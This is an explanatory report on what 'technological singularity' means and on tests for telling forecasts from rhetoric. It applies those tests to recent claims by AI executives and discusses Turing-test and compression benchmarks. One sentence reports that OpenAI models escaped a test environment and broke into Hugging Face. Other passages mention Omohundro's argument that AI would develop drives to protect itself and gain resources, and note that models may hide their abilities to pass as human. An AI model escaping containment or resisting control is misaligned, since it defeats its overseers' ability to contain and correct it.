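# When to take claims of a technological singularity seriously: tests for telling a forecast from rhetoric

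## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually because of machine intelligence, goes beyond what people can predict or control. In most versions, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that is better than they are at designing machines, and from then on the pace of invention no longer depends on human minds. The word has no agreed definition, so two people who disagree about the singularity may well have different events in mind. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews the definitions and the models behind them, which range from conceptual sketches to detailed equations of economic growth. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) later listed accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence and a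 "prediction horizon" as separate entries.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. The only record of this private conversation is Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase, which gives no date or mechanism and does not mention machines smarter than people. Von Neumann's reputation is also weak evidence for the idea. Ulam thought his friend's forecasts of the Second World War were amazingly correct, but he also recalled that von Neumann had wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after it.

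In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity without using the word. He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Much of the paper presents a theory of how groups of brain cells carry meaning, which he hoped would help engineers build the machine. He guessed that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, but that isn't evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

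Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, connected the word "singularity" with the mechanism. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said he had first used the word this way on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. He wrote a short opinion piece for *Omni* in January 1983 and, ten years later, the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) for a symposium sponsored by NASA. In the essay, he treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and thought that von Neumann had probably meant only ordinary progress, carried very far. He thought such intelligence might come from AI, but also that computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. He expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030.

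The idea reached a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the date at 2045. Kurzweil argued by extrapolating exponential trends. A reference entry on the forum LessWrong lists the usual examples: the number of transistors on a chip, internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. This approach assumes that such trends can be projected decades ahead.

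### The novelist's wall and the physicist's black hole

Vinge met the problem in his fiction before he had a name for it. "Bookworm, Run!", the first story he sold in the United States, was about artificially raising intelligence and ended with a hint of what might come of it. He wrote hard science fiction, which tries to keep to known science and work out its consequences. This is difficult for a writer who expects superhuman minds within decades, because any honest story about the further future must contain characters whose thoughts the writer cannot think. In the *Omni* piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge complained that a realistic interstellar future had become impossible to write. He said that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. By 1993 he was describing "an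 opaque wall across the future".

Novelists found ways to write around the singularity. Vinge listed a few for Blaschke: a disaster can return technology to a level that readers understand, or the superhuman minds can be kept offstage by force. In his own space operas, *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*, he invented "Zones" that limit how far technology can progress, and he could set the limits wherever he needed them for the plot. Other writers used the word differently. In a 1989 story by Stiegler, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, the singularity is just a time when change comes too fast for people to keep up. A passage in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996) describes a future in which people control the singularity as they learned to control fire, nearly the reverse of what Vinge meant. By 1994, a contributor to the magazine *Science Fiction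 Eye* was joking that excited talk of the singularity was the symptom of an illness.

The wall is a real limit for writers, but it is poor evidence about machines, because only a writer who already expects superhuman minds runs into it. Vinge himself said in the same interview that the singularity might not happen and that his training in mathematics gave him no special authority on the question. His bibliography, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

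Vinge's *Omni* piece compares the coming transition to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that light cannot escape. An observer outside its boundary, the event horizon, receives no signal from within. The singularity itself lies at the centre, where the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, give an infinite density and stop yielding usable answers. Vinge's comparison draws on both the horizon, which hides what lies beyond it, and the centre, where known laws break down.

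In the slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) explains the name as an analogy. A black hole has a sharp edge that things can cross in only one direction, and nobody outside can learn anything about the far side. Technological change need not have any of these features. Physicists derived black holes from a well-tested theory and can calculate where a simple black hole's horizon lies from its mass, but nobody has a comparable theory of invention. Many physicists also take the infinity at the centre as a sign that general relativity fails there and needs replacing. An infinity in a curve of technical progress would deserve the same suspicion.

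### Four senses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, complained that people were mixing up separate ideas, and distinguished three schools: the event horizon, accelerating change and the intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, 2007). In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of Good's argument, Chalmers (2010) also recognised a fourth, strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

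One meaning of "singularity" is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Vinge used the word this way, and the usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. To know where Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as it does. The example shows less than the people who use it want, because a spectator who cannot foresee a single move can still predict who will win. Similarly, we might know something about the outcome of a superhuman mind's actions without being able to foresee the details.

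Kurzweil's sense, steadily accelerating change, is nearly the opposite. Technology helps to make better technology, so change speeds up, following curves smooth enough to forecast from. The typical curve is exponential, meaning that the quantity grows by the same percentage every year. Something that doubles every two years is 32 times as large after ten years and about a thousand times as large after twenty. An exponential quantity is finite at every date, and no moment on its curve differs in kind from any other. The apparent bend in the curve on a chart moves when the scale of the axis changes.

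An intelligence explosion in Good's sense must be caused by machines that improve machines. Chalmers treats this as the core meaning of "singularity". His argument ends with an intelligence at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, but it does not require infinite intelligence. In the strong version that Yudkowsky describes, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, the chain would die out after about ten improvements in all.

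The fourth sense belongs to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or loses its definition. Chalmers quotes an example that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work as the designers experience them, and that the designers are themselves AI systems running on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

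$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After ten doublings, the machines run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and infinitely many more doublings have to fit into the last 34 hours or so of the four years. Chalmers points out that known physics does not allow the doubling to go on forever, so the argument fails as a description of the world, although its arithmetic is correct. He adds that speed and intelligence might still be pushed to the physical limits, which could lie far above human level. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing its estimate.

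A claim about the singularity can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. Three imagined futures make the point:

| Course of events | Does prediction fail? | Does change accelerate? | Is it an intelligence explosion? | Does anything reach infinity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers double computing power every two years for a century | No | Yes | No | No |
| Human inventors change the world so fast that nobody can foresee the next decade, and no machine outthinks them | Yes | Yes | No | No |
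| AI systems design their successors, pass far beyond human ability in two years, then level off at physical limits | In large part | Yes, until the levelling off | Yes | No |

Yudkowsky notes that the strong versions of his three schools tend to contradict each other, though the modest versions support each other. For example, someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, assumes that what those machines do is predictable and that they will work at the old human pace. He also mentions an older definition, from an FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, in which the singularity is the moment when technology develops fastest, so progress slows afterward.

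The word is still ambiguous. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, while describing it as one continuing exponential without a decisive tipping point. That may be a fair description of accelerating change, but he did not claim an explosion in Good's sense, much less an infinity. A listener who knows the word from Vinge or Good will probably think he meant an explosion.

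### The loop from AI to better AI

Recent arguments mostly concern the intelligence explosion and use terms from AI research. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training determines these numbers automatically. A computer runs the model on many examples, measures how far its answers miss, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the miss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A high score shows that a model can do those tasks, but how well it predicts performance on other tasks is often disputed. AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making better models by devising training methods, writing code, collecting data and running experiments.

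Part of that labour goes into getting the same result from less computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model to predict text as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages out at a factor of about two and a half a year. But two end points cannot show whether the yearly rate is rising, or how much of the work AI did. The figure fits accelerating change well, but it doesn't settle whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

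In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build better ones, with or without human participation. Cunningham and colleagues found that people use this term inconsistently too. The widest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes machine tools and almost every other technology since the dawn of humanity. A narrow definition covers only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. An engineer who reports that recursive self-improvement has begun may mean that colleagues use a model to write code for its successor, while the audience imagines a laboratory with no people in it. To avoid this ambiguity, Cunningham and colleagues ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps getting faster even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

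Cunningham and colleagues also define "intelligence explosion" strictly, as AI capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time. Few others do. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used it for a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, and they treated "technological singularity" as another name for it. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, requires only rapid and accelerating AI progress, whether it comes from better software alone or also needs better chips and more chip factories. People also use the phrase more loosely to mean several years of progress within months. If AI systems made a decade of progress in one year and then hit a ceiling, Forethought could call that an explosion and Cunningham and colleagues could not, even if they agreed about what had happened. From here on,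 this report uses "intelligence explosion" to mean AI progress that speeds up greatly because AI does the work of improving AI, except where a source's stricter definition matters to its result.

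## Five tests that separate a forecast from a figure of speech

Even when people agree on what "singularity" means, the same sentence about it can be a forecast, which events could prove wrong, or a way of saying that the times are extraordinary. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) developed methods for working out what a claim about AI commits its author to, and tried them on five well-known cases.

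### What makes a statement a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues say that a prediction constrains what people should expect, so someone who believes it expects to see different things from someone who doesn't. They connect this with falsifiability. The philosopher Karl Popper called a statement falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "Every swan is white" is falsifiable, because a black swan would refute it. "A singularity will happen one day" is not, because one could still come no matter how long we have waited. Adding "before 2045" makes it falsifiable, provided that people agree on what would count as a singularity. Armstrong and colleagues treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, but they note that this is a choice of focus and that they do not claim untestable statements are meaningless.

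A prediction doesn't need a date. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish four types:

- Timelines and outcomes give dates for milestones, such as a machine passing for human in a typed conversation by 2000.
- Scenarios say what follows if some condition holds. One example is that a human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it cost little to run and people could copy it easily.
- Plans say that a particular method will reach a goal, such as building AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
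- "Issues and metastatements" are general claims about AI or the whole field, including arguments that AI is impossible.

The type matters because it would be unfair to judge all four by the same standard. The core of Good's argument is a scenario of what would happen once somebody had built an ultraintelligent machine. It could be sound even if every guess about the date were wrong.

### The tests

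The list below is this report's own synthesis. Four of its questions, on measurement, mechanism, observation and scoring, adapt methods from Armstrong and colleagues. The fifth, on conduct, is an addition.

1. Does the speaker name a quantity that other people can measure? Armstrong and colleagues mention a prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040. Before the date can mean anything, a reader has to work out what would count as an Omega point and, even more importantly, what wouldn't.
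2. Does the speaker give a mechanism and say what could stop it? A causal model shows how the conclusion would change if the facts were different. A trend line only assumes that a pattern will continue. It also matters whether the mechanism needs "grind", meaning effort and resources that reach the goal fairly predictably, or "insight", meaning new ideas that nobody can schedule.
3. Does the speaker say what we should observe beforehand, and what would count against the claim? Nobody can run experiments on a machine that doesn't exist yet, so Armstrong and colleagues want forecasters to connect their predictions with evidence from the near future.
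4. Does the speaker give a date or a probability that others can score? Experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who forecast AI rarely do.
5. Do the people who make the claim do, or propose, what would make sense if it were true? If a geologist announces that a volcano will erupt this month and then rents a house on its slope, her neighbours have reason to ask what she meant.

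Scoring a probability takes a little arithmetic, since a single event can't refute "there is a 10 per cent chance". A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

A lower score is better. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reported in July 2026 that traders on the betting site Polymarket saw an 11 per cent chance of OpenAI announcing artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the year. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. The traders score 0.012 if no announcement comes and 0.79 if one does. Their average score over a hundred such questions would be much better evidence of their judgement than a single result. They are also betting on an announcement, which is much easier to check than AGI itself.

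Adding up passes and fails would be a mistake, because the tests overlap and some are weaker than others. A claim without a measurable quantity usually also fails the tests of observation and scoring, because there is nothing definite to watch for or to date. The test of conduct is the weakest of the five, because a speaker's sincerity or consistency doesn't settle whether the claim is right. It is most useful for showing which of several meanings the speaker intended.

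### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

In 2025 and 2026, three of the best-known executives in AI, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, said that the singularity was here or close. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), a sceptical essay by a mathematician, quotes two statements from 2025. According to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a third when he closed the opening show of Google's developer conference in May 2026, after some internal debate about whether to say it. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports Altman's remark on the podcast *Relentless*. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) covers a later post by Musk on X, which it dates to 22 November.

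| Date | Speaker | Words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2025 | Musk | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." | Klainerman |
| June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." | Klainerman |
| 19 May 2026 | Hassabis | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | Semafor |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | ABC News |
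| 22 November 2026 | Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" | El Cronista |

Musk had also declared the singularity in January 2026 (IBTimes UK) and again a few weeks before Altman's podcast (The Week, *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). Altman made his remark about 17 minutes into a 70-minute episode about startups (Küstür, 2026, *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*), while answering a question about what drives the heads of technology companies (The Indian Express, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*). The headlines presented the remark as an announcement, although it would be unfair to expect a technical definition in the middle of such an answer.

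Altman named no quantity, so reporters supplied their own definitions. ABC News defined the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. The Week defined it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with that improvement, and IBTimes UK added that AI must also surpass human intelligence. The first definition could be met today while the last was decades away. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in July that, as far as he knew, "none of them has actually defined what they mean". This is less fair to Hassabis, who had told Semafor in May that, on his interpretation, the word "means the era that we're in". But that definition makes the singularity's arrival almost true by definition. It also fits badly with "foothills", which suggests that the singularity is still ahead.

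Altman's exponential curve describes a trend but not the mechanism behind it. He said "the curve can go one way or another", so he thinks something could divert it, but he didn't say what. Klainerman thinks people who predict an explosion should explain the mechanism. Today's systems get better at objectives that people set for them, and he wants to know how such a process could produce new conceptual frameworks and keep transforming them ever faster. Hassabis gave the beginnings of an answer in his interview. He said that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were becoming useful, that coding was starting to work properly, and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. These could be steps in a loop, but he did not say how strongly each drives the next.

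In one post, Musk supported his claim by citing AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and others that had solved open mathematical problems, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. But he chose these events after they had happened, and other people interpret them differently. In the best-known hack, in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that this showed incompetent security and had nothing to do with superintelligence. There would be less room for dispute if Musk had said in advance what kind of hack would mark the singularity and what kind would not.

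Altman and Hassabis have both done better elsewhere. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected AI to produce new scientific insights by 2026 and robots to do physical work in the real world by 2027, according to The Indian Express. Hassabis proposed an "Einstein test" for AGI, according to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*. Researchers would cut off a model's knowledge at 1901 and see whether it could make the discoveries that Einstein published in 1905, such as special relativity. A model that failed would not be AGI by this standard. However, the test is for AGI, not a singularity, and it would be hard to run properly because there is far less text from before 1901 to train a model on.

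Saying that the singularity is happening "now" doesn't give others a date they can score. Musk said in February 2025 that humanity was on the event horizon, then announced the singularity's arrival at least three times in 2026. No observation forced him to withdraw or confirm any of these statements. Altman also predicted in 2025 that AI would exceed human intelligence across the board by 2030, according to IBTimes UK. If he still thinks this might take until 2030, his singularity can begin years before machines outthink people, so he can't mean the explosion that Good described.

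Altman's proposals also suggest that he means something mild by "singularity". On the podcast, he acknowledged "very real safety issues" but said that trading liberty for safety had always been a loss in the long run, and that OpenAI would put AI in people's hands. That position is reasonable if the singularity is a period of fast progress that society can steer, but strange if he believes AI is slipping out of human control. Hassabis places the singularity ahead of us and, consistent with that, called in July for "urgent action" in the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

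Armstrong and colleagues also recommend imagining that somebody else had made the prediction, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If the archbishop had said that we are now in the singularity, nobody would have found anything in the sentence to investigate. Altman sees models before the public does, so he has information that the archbishop lacks, but he didn't cite any of it. His July remark is best read as a figure of speech, though his 2025 essay contains forecasts that deserve checking.

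### How anyone would know

Marcus tried out several definitions himself. If the singularity means that technology has escaped human control, he answered that people can still switch the systems off. If it means that humans have merged with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil imagines, it plainly hasn't happened. If it means machines far beyond any expert, he found the idea "laughable". He thought current AI could do at most two of the ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. According to Live Science, the ten include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting persuasive legal briefs without invented cases and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

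This is a much better basis for an argument than the statements he was attacking, although people will disagree about what deserves an Oscar. The count dates from July, however. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, so the list needs a recount before anyone uses it. Marcus's other evidence, that employers are rehiring people after boasting of replacing them with AI, is weaker, because companies have many reasons to hire. But he does give a time frame by predicting no singularity this decade. According to The Week, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the whole discussion as "made up", a denial as hard to check as Altman's claim.

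The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that we would notice a singularity as it happened. The Week quotes him comparing it to falling into a black hole, where a person glides over the event horizon while everything seems the same as before. If he is right, neither Altman's sense that the moment has come nor anyone else's sense that life goes on as usual is evidence. Bostrom still named two things to look for. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but says that current AI lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience.

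Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that we could identify the singularity only in hindsight. From any point on an exponential curve, he said, the way ahead looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat. He is right about the curve. If a quantity doubles every year, people in 1990, 2026 and 2060 would all see the next year's growth equal everything achieved so far, so feeling that they were at a turning point would not be evidence that they were. A change in the doubling time would be better evidence, because it stays constant in exponential growth but would shrink, at least for a while, in an intelligence explosion. Researchers could therefore detect an explosion early, after a few unusually short doublings, though they would still have to rule out other causes, such as a surge of investment.

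Crowcroft himself suggested such a milestone, the point at which improvements in AI come mainly from AI that writes and optimises its own code. He thinks this is "slowly arriving", though he notes that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week also quotes, object to comparing human and machine intelligence at all, because there is "no single ladder" for both to climb. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, made a similar point when he replied to Musk's November post that superintelligence had apparently arrived before fully self-driving cars. These uneven abilities are a serious problem for definitions that require machines to be smarter than people in general. They are less of a problem for a definition based on how fast AI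 improves, since they can still improve at a measurable rate.

### Hard cases

The first test applies to Vinge's claim that there is a wall across the future, beyond which we can't predict. If he is right, good forecasters should get worse as the wall approaches, and this can be tested even though nobody can say what to measure on the far side. Researchers could ask forecasters similar questions about technology every year, always twelve months ahead, and track their Brier scores. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If experienced forecasters drifted towards that score, Vinge's claim would gain support, and if they stayed well below it, the wall would not be close.

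This version is weaker than the original, as often happens when someone extracts a testable claim from a sweeping one. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of Bruce Edmonds, who showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. His result still allows for a program that beats every human at everything humans ever do, even though it sounds as if it rules out AI. Someone who says that nobody can see past the singularity also can't consistently say whether it will be good. Altman called it "hugely positive, awesome for the world", which he couldn't know if nobody can see past it.

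Fiction with dates in it has to be handled differently. Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) includes conversations with Molly, an imaginary woman living through the coming century. Armstrong and colleagues say that such a story is neither a prediction nor evidence, but that its characters' reactions imply something about how real people would behave. They extract two claims from it. The first is that people will perceive feelings in AI systems, even if those feelings are unlike human ones. They consider this fairly safe, because people have seen minds in storms, trees and simple chatbots. The second, which they consider controversial, is that social ties will hold a mixed society of humans and machines together. AI minds, they note, may be too alien for human social pressure to work on them.

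Readers can treat *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that tells its forecast as a story, in the same way, by taking out the dated claims and scoring each of them separately. Suppose that a story contains ten independent events, each with a probability of 80 per cent. The chance that all ten happen is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

so the story as a whole will probably turn out wrong even if its author judged every event well. Every added detail lowers this chance, though it may make the story more convincing to read.

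A precise equation does well on measurement and scoring even if it has no causal explanation. One published in 1960, for instance, predicted that world population would become infinite in November 2026. Armstrong and colleagues propose testing such models by asking whether the pattern would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They apply this test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who used the timing of earlier transformations, such as farming and industry, to estimate when the next would come. A different climate could have delayed farming, and a Europe without large coal reserves might have industrialised later. If those dates were partly accidents, a formula fitted to them is weak evidence of when the next transformation will come.

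Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does better on this check. It is hard to imagine the last fifty years of technological civilisation without it, except perhaps in a world without free markets, which the law seems to assume. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is about as robust as Moore's law when applied to computing. But extending it to the evolution of life and all of human technology would require that no meteor impact or plague could have changed the schedule, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it is best seen as "a literary device". The check depends on our beliefs about how history could have gone, and those beliefs could be wrong.

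The last case is a sincere but vague warning. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no mechanism, date or probability. But warning that something could happen requires less evidence than predicting that it will. Armstrong and colleagues draw this distinction in their analysis of Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goal would develop drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. They find it nearly certain that such drives could emerge. The stronger claim, that the drives very probably would emerge, depends on further assumptions, such as that advanced AI systems will have fairly simple goals.

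Readers can reasonably expect a warning, then, to include one credible path to the harm, but not a date. The test of conduct also matters more for a warning. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the signers included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose companies were among the most aggressive developers of the technology. They could reply that others would build it anyway, with less care. People can examine that claim about how rivals would behave.

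### Two objections

A vague claim can still be true, which is the obvious objection to these tests, and Armstrong and colleagues give an example that supports it. In 1955, four leading scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where ten people would spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. The scientists had relevant experience, divided the problem sensibly and expected a significant advance. Ten years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, published a combative paper that compared the field to alchemy. The proposal looked much more reliable at the time, but it turned out to be far too optimistic. Dreyfus was right about many of the difficulties, including the ambiguity of human language, though he went too far when he suggested that computers might be close to their limits.

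The tests would probably have favoured the Dartmouth group, so a claim that does well on them still has to be checked against what happens. When a claim fails them, the sensible response is to ask the speaker for a clearer version or to write one. That version has to be fair, because people are tempted to exaggerate an opponent's claim until it is easy to refute and to weaken their own until nothing could refute it. Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version before asking whether it is true.

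Precision can be a rhetorical device too. An exact year suggests that somebody has done a calculation, and audiences remember it better than a range. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects an intelligence explosion once some measure of AI has grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. If the measure doubles every six months, the date is 2031, and if it doubles every year, the date is 2036. A forecaster who knows only that the doubling time is between six months and a year, but announces 2031, has hidden five years of uncertainty. If the thousandfold threshold is also a guess, even the range from 2031 to 2036 is too narrow. Listeners can check for this by asking how the forecaster got the date and how much it would change with different inputs.

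## Language skill as a measure of machine intelligence

A forecast of the singularity needs a quantity that other people can measure, and language skill is one of the oldest candidates. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer, and both try to seem human. The messages are typed so that the judge can't go by looks or voice. If judges can't reliably pick out the computer, it counts as intelligent. Turing adapted this from a parlour game in which the judge has to tell a man from a woman.

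*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets out opposing views of the Turing test, and in it Kurzweil gave the usual reason for choosing language. A conversation can jump from any subject to any other, so a competent judge can quickly touch on everything that people know and feel. Chess tests only one skill, but Kurzweil thought no set of tricks would get a machine through a properly designed conversation without fully human intelligence.

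### Predicting text

Text compression gives a number without needing a judge. A program that predicts a text well can store it in less space, because it can give short codes to the words it expects and save the long codes for surprises. If the program gives the next word a probability $p$, the ideal code for that word has a length of

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} \text{ bits}$$

A word with a 50 per cent chance takes one bit to encode, and a word with one chance in 1,024 takes ten. Predicting well takes some knowledge of language and the world. Matt Mahoney, who set up a benchmark for text compression, gives the example of "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach". The two phrases sound much alike, but a good model of English assigns the first a higher probability.

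The Hutter Prize applies this idea in a contest to compress the first gigabyte of a snapshot of Wikipedia. Its organisers argue in *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* that intelligence is difficult to define but "file sizes are hard numbers". Under the contest's rules, set out in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, anyone who beats the record by one per cent receives one per cent of a nominal €500,000. The organisers have paid out €29,945 so far. The record is about 110 megabytes, or 0.88 bits for each eight-bit character of the original.

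The file size is measurable, but it may not be a good measure of language skill. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the winning programs learn grammar and meaning or "just formatting", and suspects that recent entries are tuned to the peculiarities of this one file. Mahoney's ranking also adds the size of the decompression program to that of the compressed file, so that nobody can hide the encyclopaedia inside the program. Today's leading language models learned by predicting text, just as the theory recommends, but they take up far more than a gigabyte. They would lose under this rule however well they predicted Wikipedia, so the record is a poor measure of the state of AI.

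### The bet on 2029

Turing didn't say how long the conversation should last or how skilled the judge should be. Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, had to settle such details when they bet $20,000 on the test in 2002. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity.

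The rules are in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The judges must not know the people, and all the candidates may lie about their lives. The computer then has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

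The second test makes the bet much harder to win. If every judge calls the computer human but ranks it second from the bottom, its median rank is 2. At most one person can have a median that low, so the computer fails. A session consists of at least three such trials. The general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, which leaves an important detail to a committee of Kurzweil, Kapor (or their representatives) and a third member.

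The bet is still open. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether a computer would pass under these rules in time, and 525 forecasters together put the chance at 85 per cent. Kurzweil has not tried to claim the money early. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that he denied that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, had passed, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

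Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a much stronger result in 2025. Each participant chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to decide which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, which was not statistically different from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, no earlier study using Turing's set-up had found that judges took machines for human as often as they did real people. The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (Dolan 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual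 humans*).

Kapor argued that most human knowledge comes from having a body and is never written down, so a machine that learned by scanning a library would be as easy to unmask as an "idiot savant". Language models learned mostly from text, yet most participants failed to unmask the best one in five minutes, which counts against part of his case. But the bet requires a two-hour interview, which gives a judge time to come back to an earlier answer and look for contradictions.

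The study's lower scores are a reason to doubt the test. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's sentences back into questions, fooled participants 23 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which had no instructions to play a character, fooled them 21 per cent of the time. The two scores are about equal, even though GPT-4o can write software and summarise a contract and ELIZA cannot. The test measures how well a system passes for human, which depends heavily on whether it has been told to. Jones lists "fallibility" among the human traits that the better-prompted models displayed, so a system may have to hide some of its abilities to pass. Researchers largely dropped the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), although its focus on human likeness still shapes discussion of AGI.

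### Seconds per word

Translated, a company in Rome that sells human and machine translation, made the most literal attempt to measure the distance to the singularity through language. It used Time to Edit, the average time per word that a professional translator spends checking and correcting a machine's translation. In *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, the company reported in 2022 on more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 of its best-performing freelancers, who worked in an editing program called Matecat.

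Time to Edit is a sensible measure of translation quality because it captures the effort of correcting a machine's output, in work that clients paid for. The usual automatic scores compare the output with a reference translation or count the changes an editor made. A single wrong character counts as one small change, even when it reverses the meaning of a sentence and takes a translator a minute to work out.

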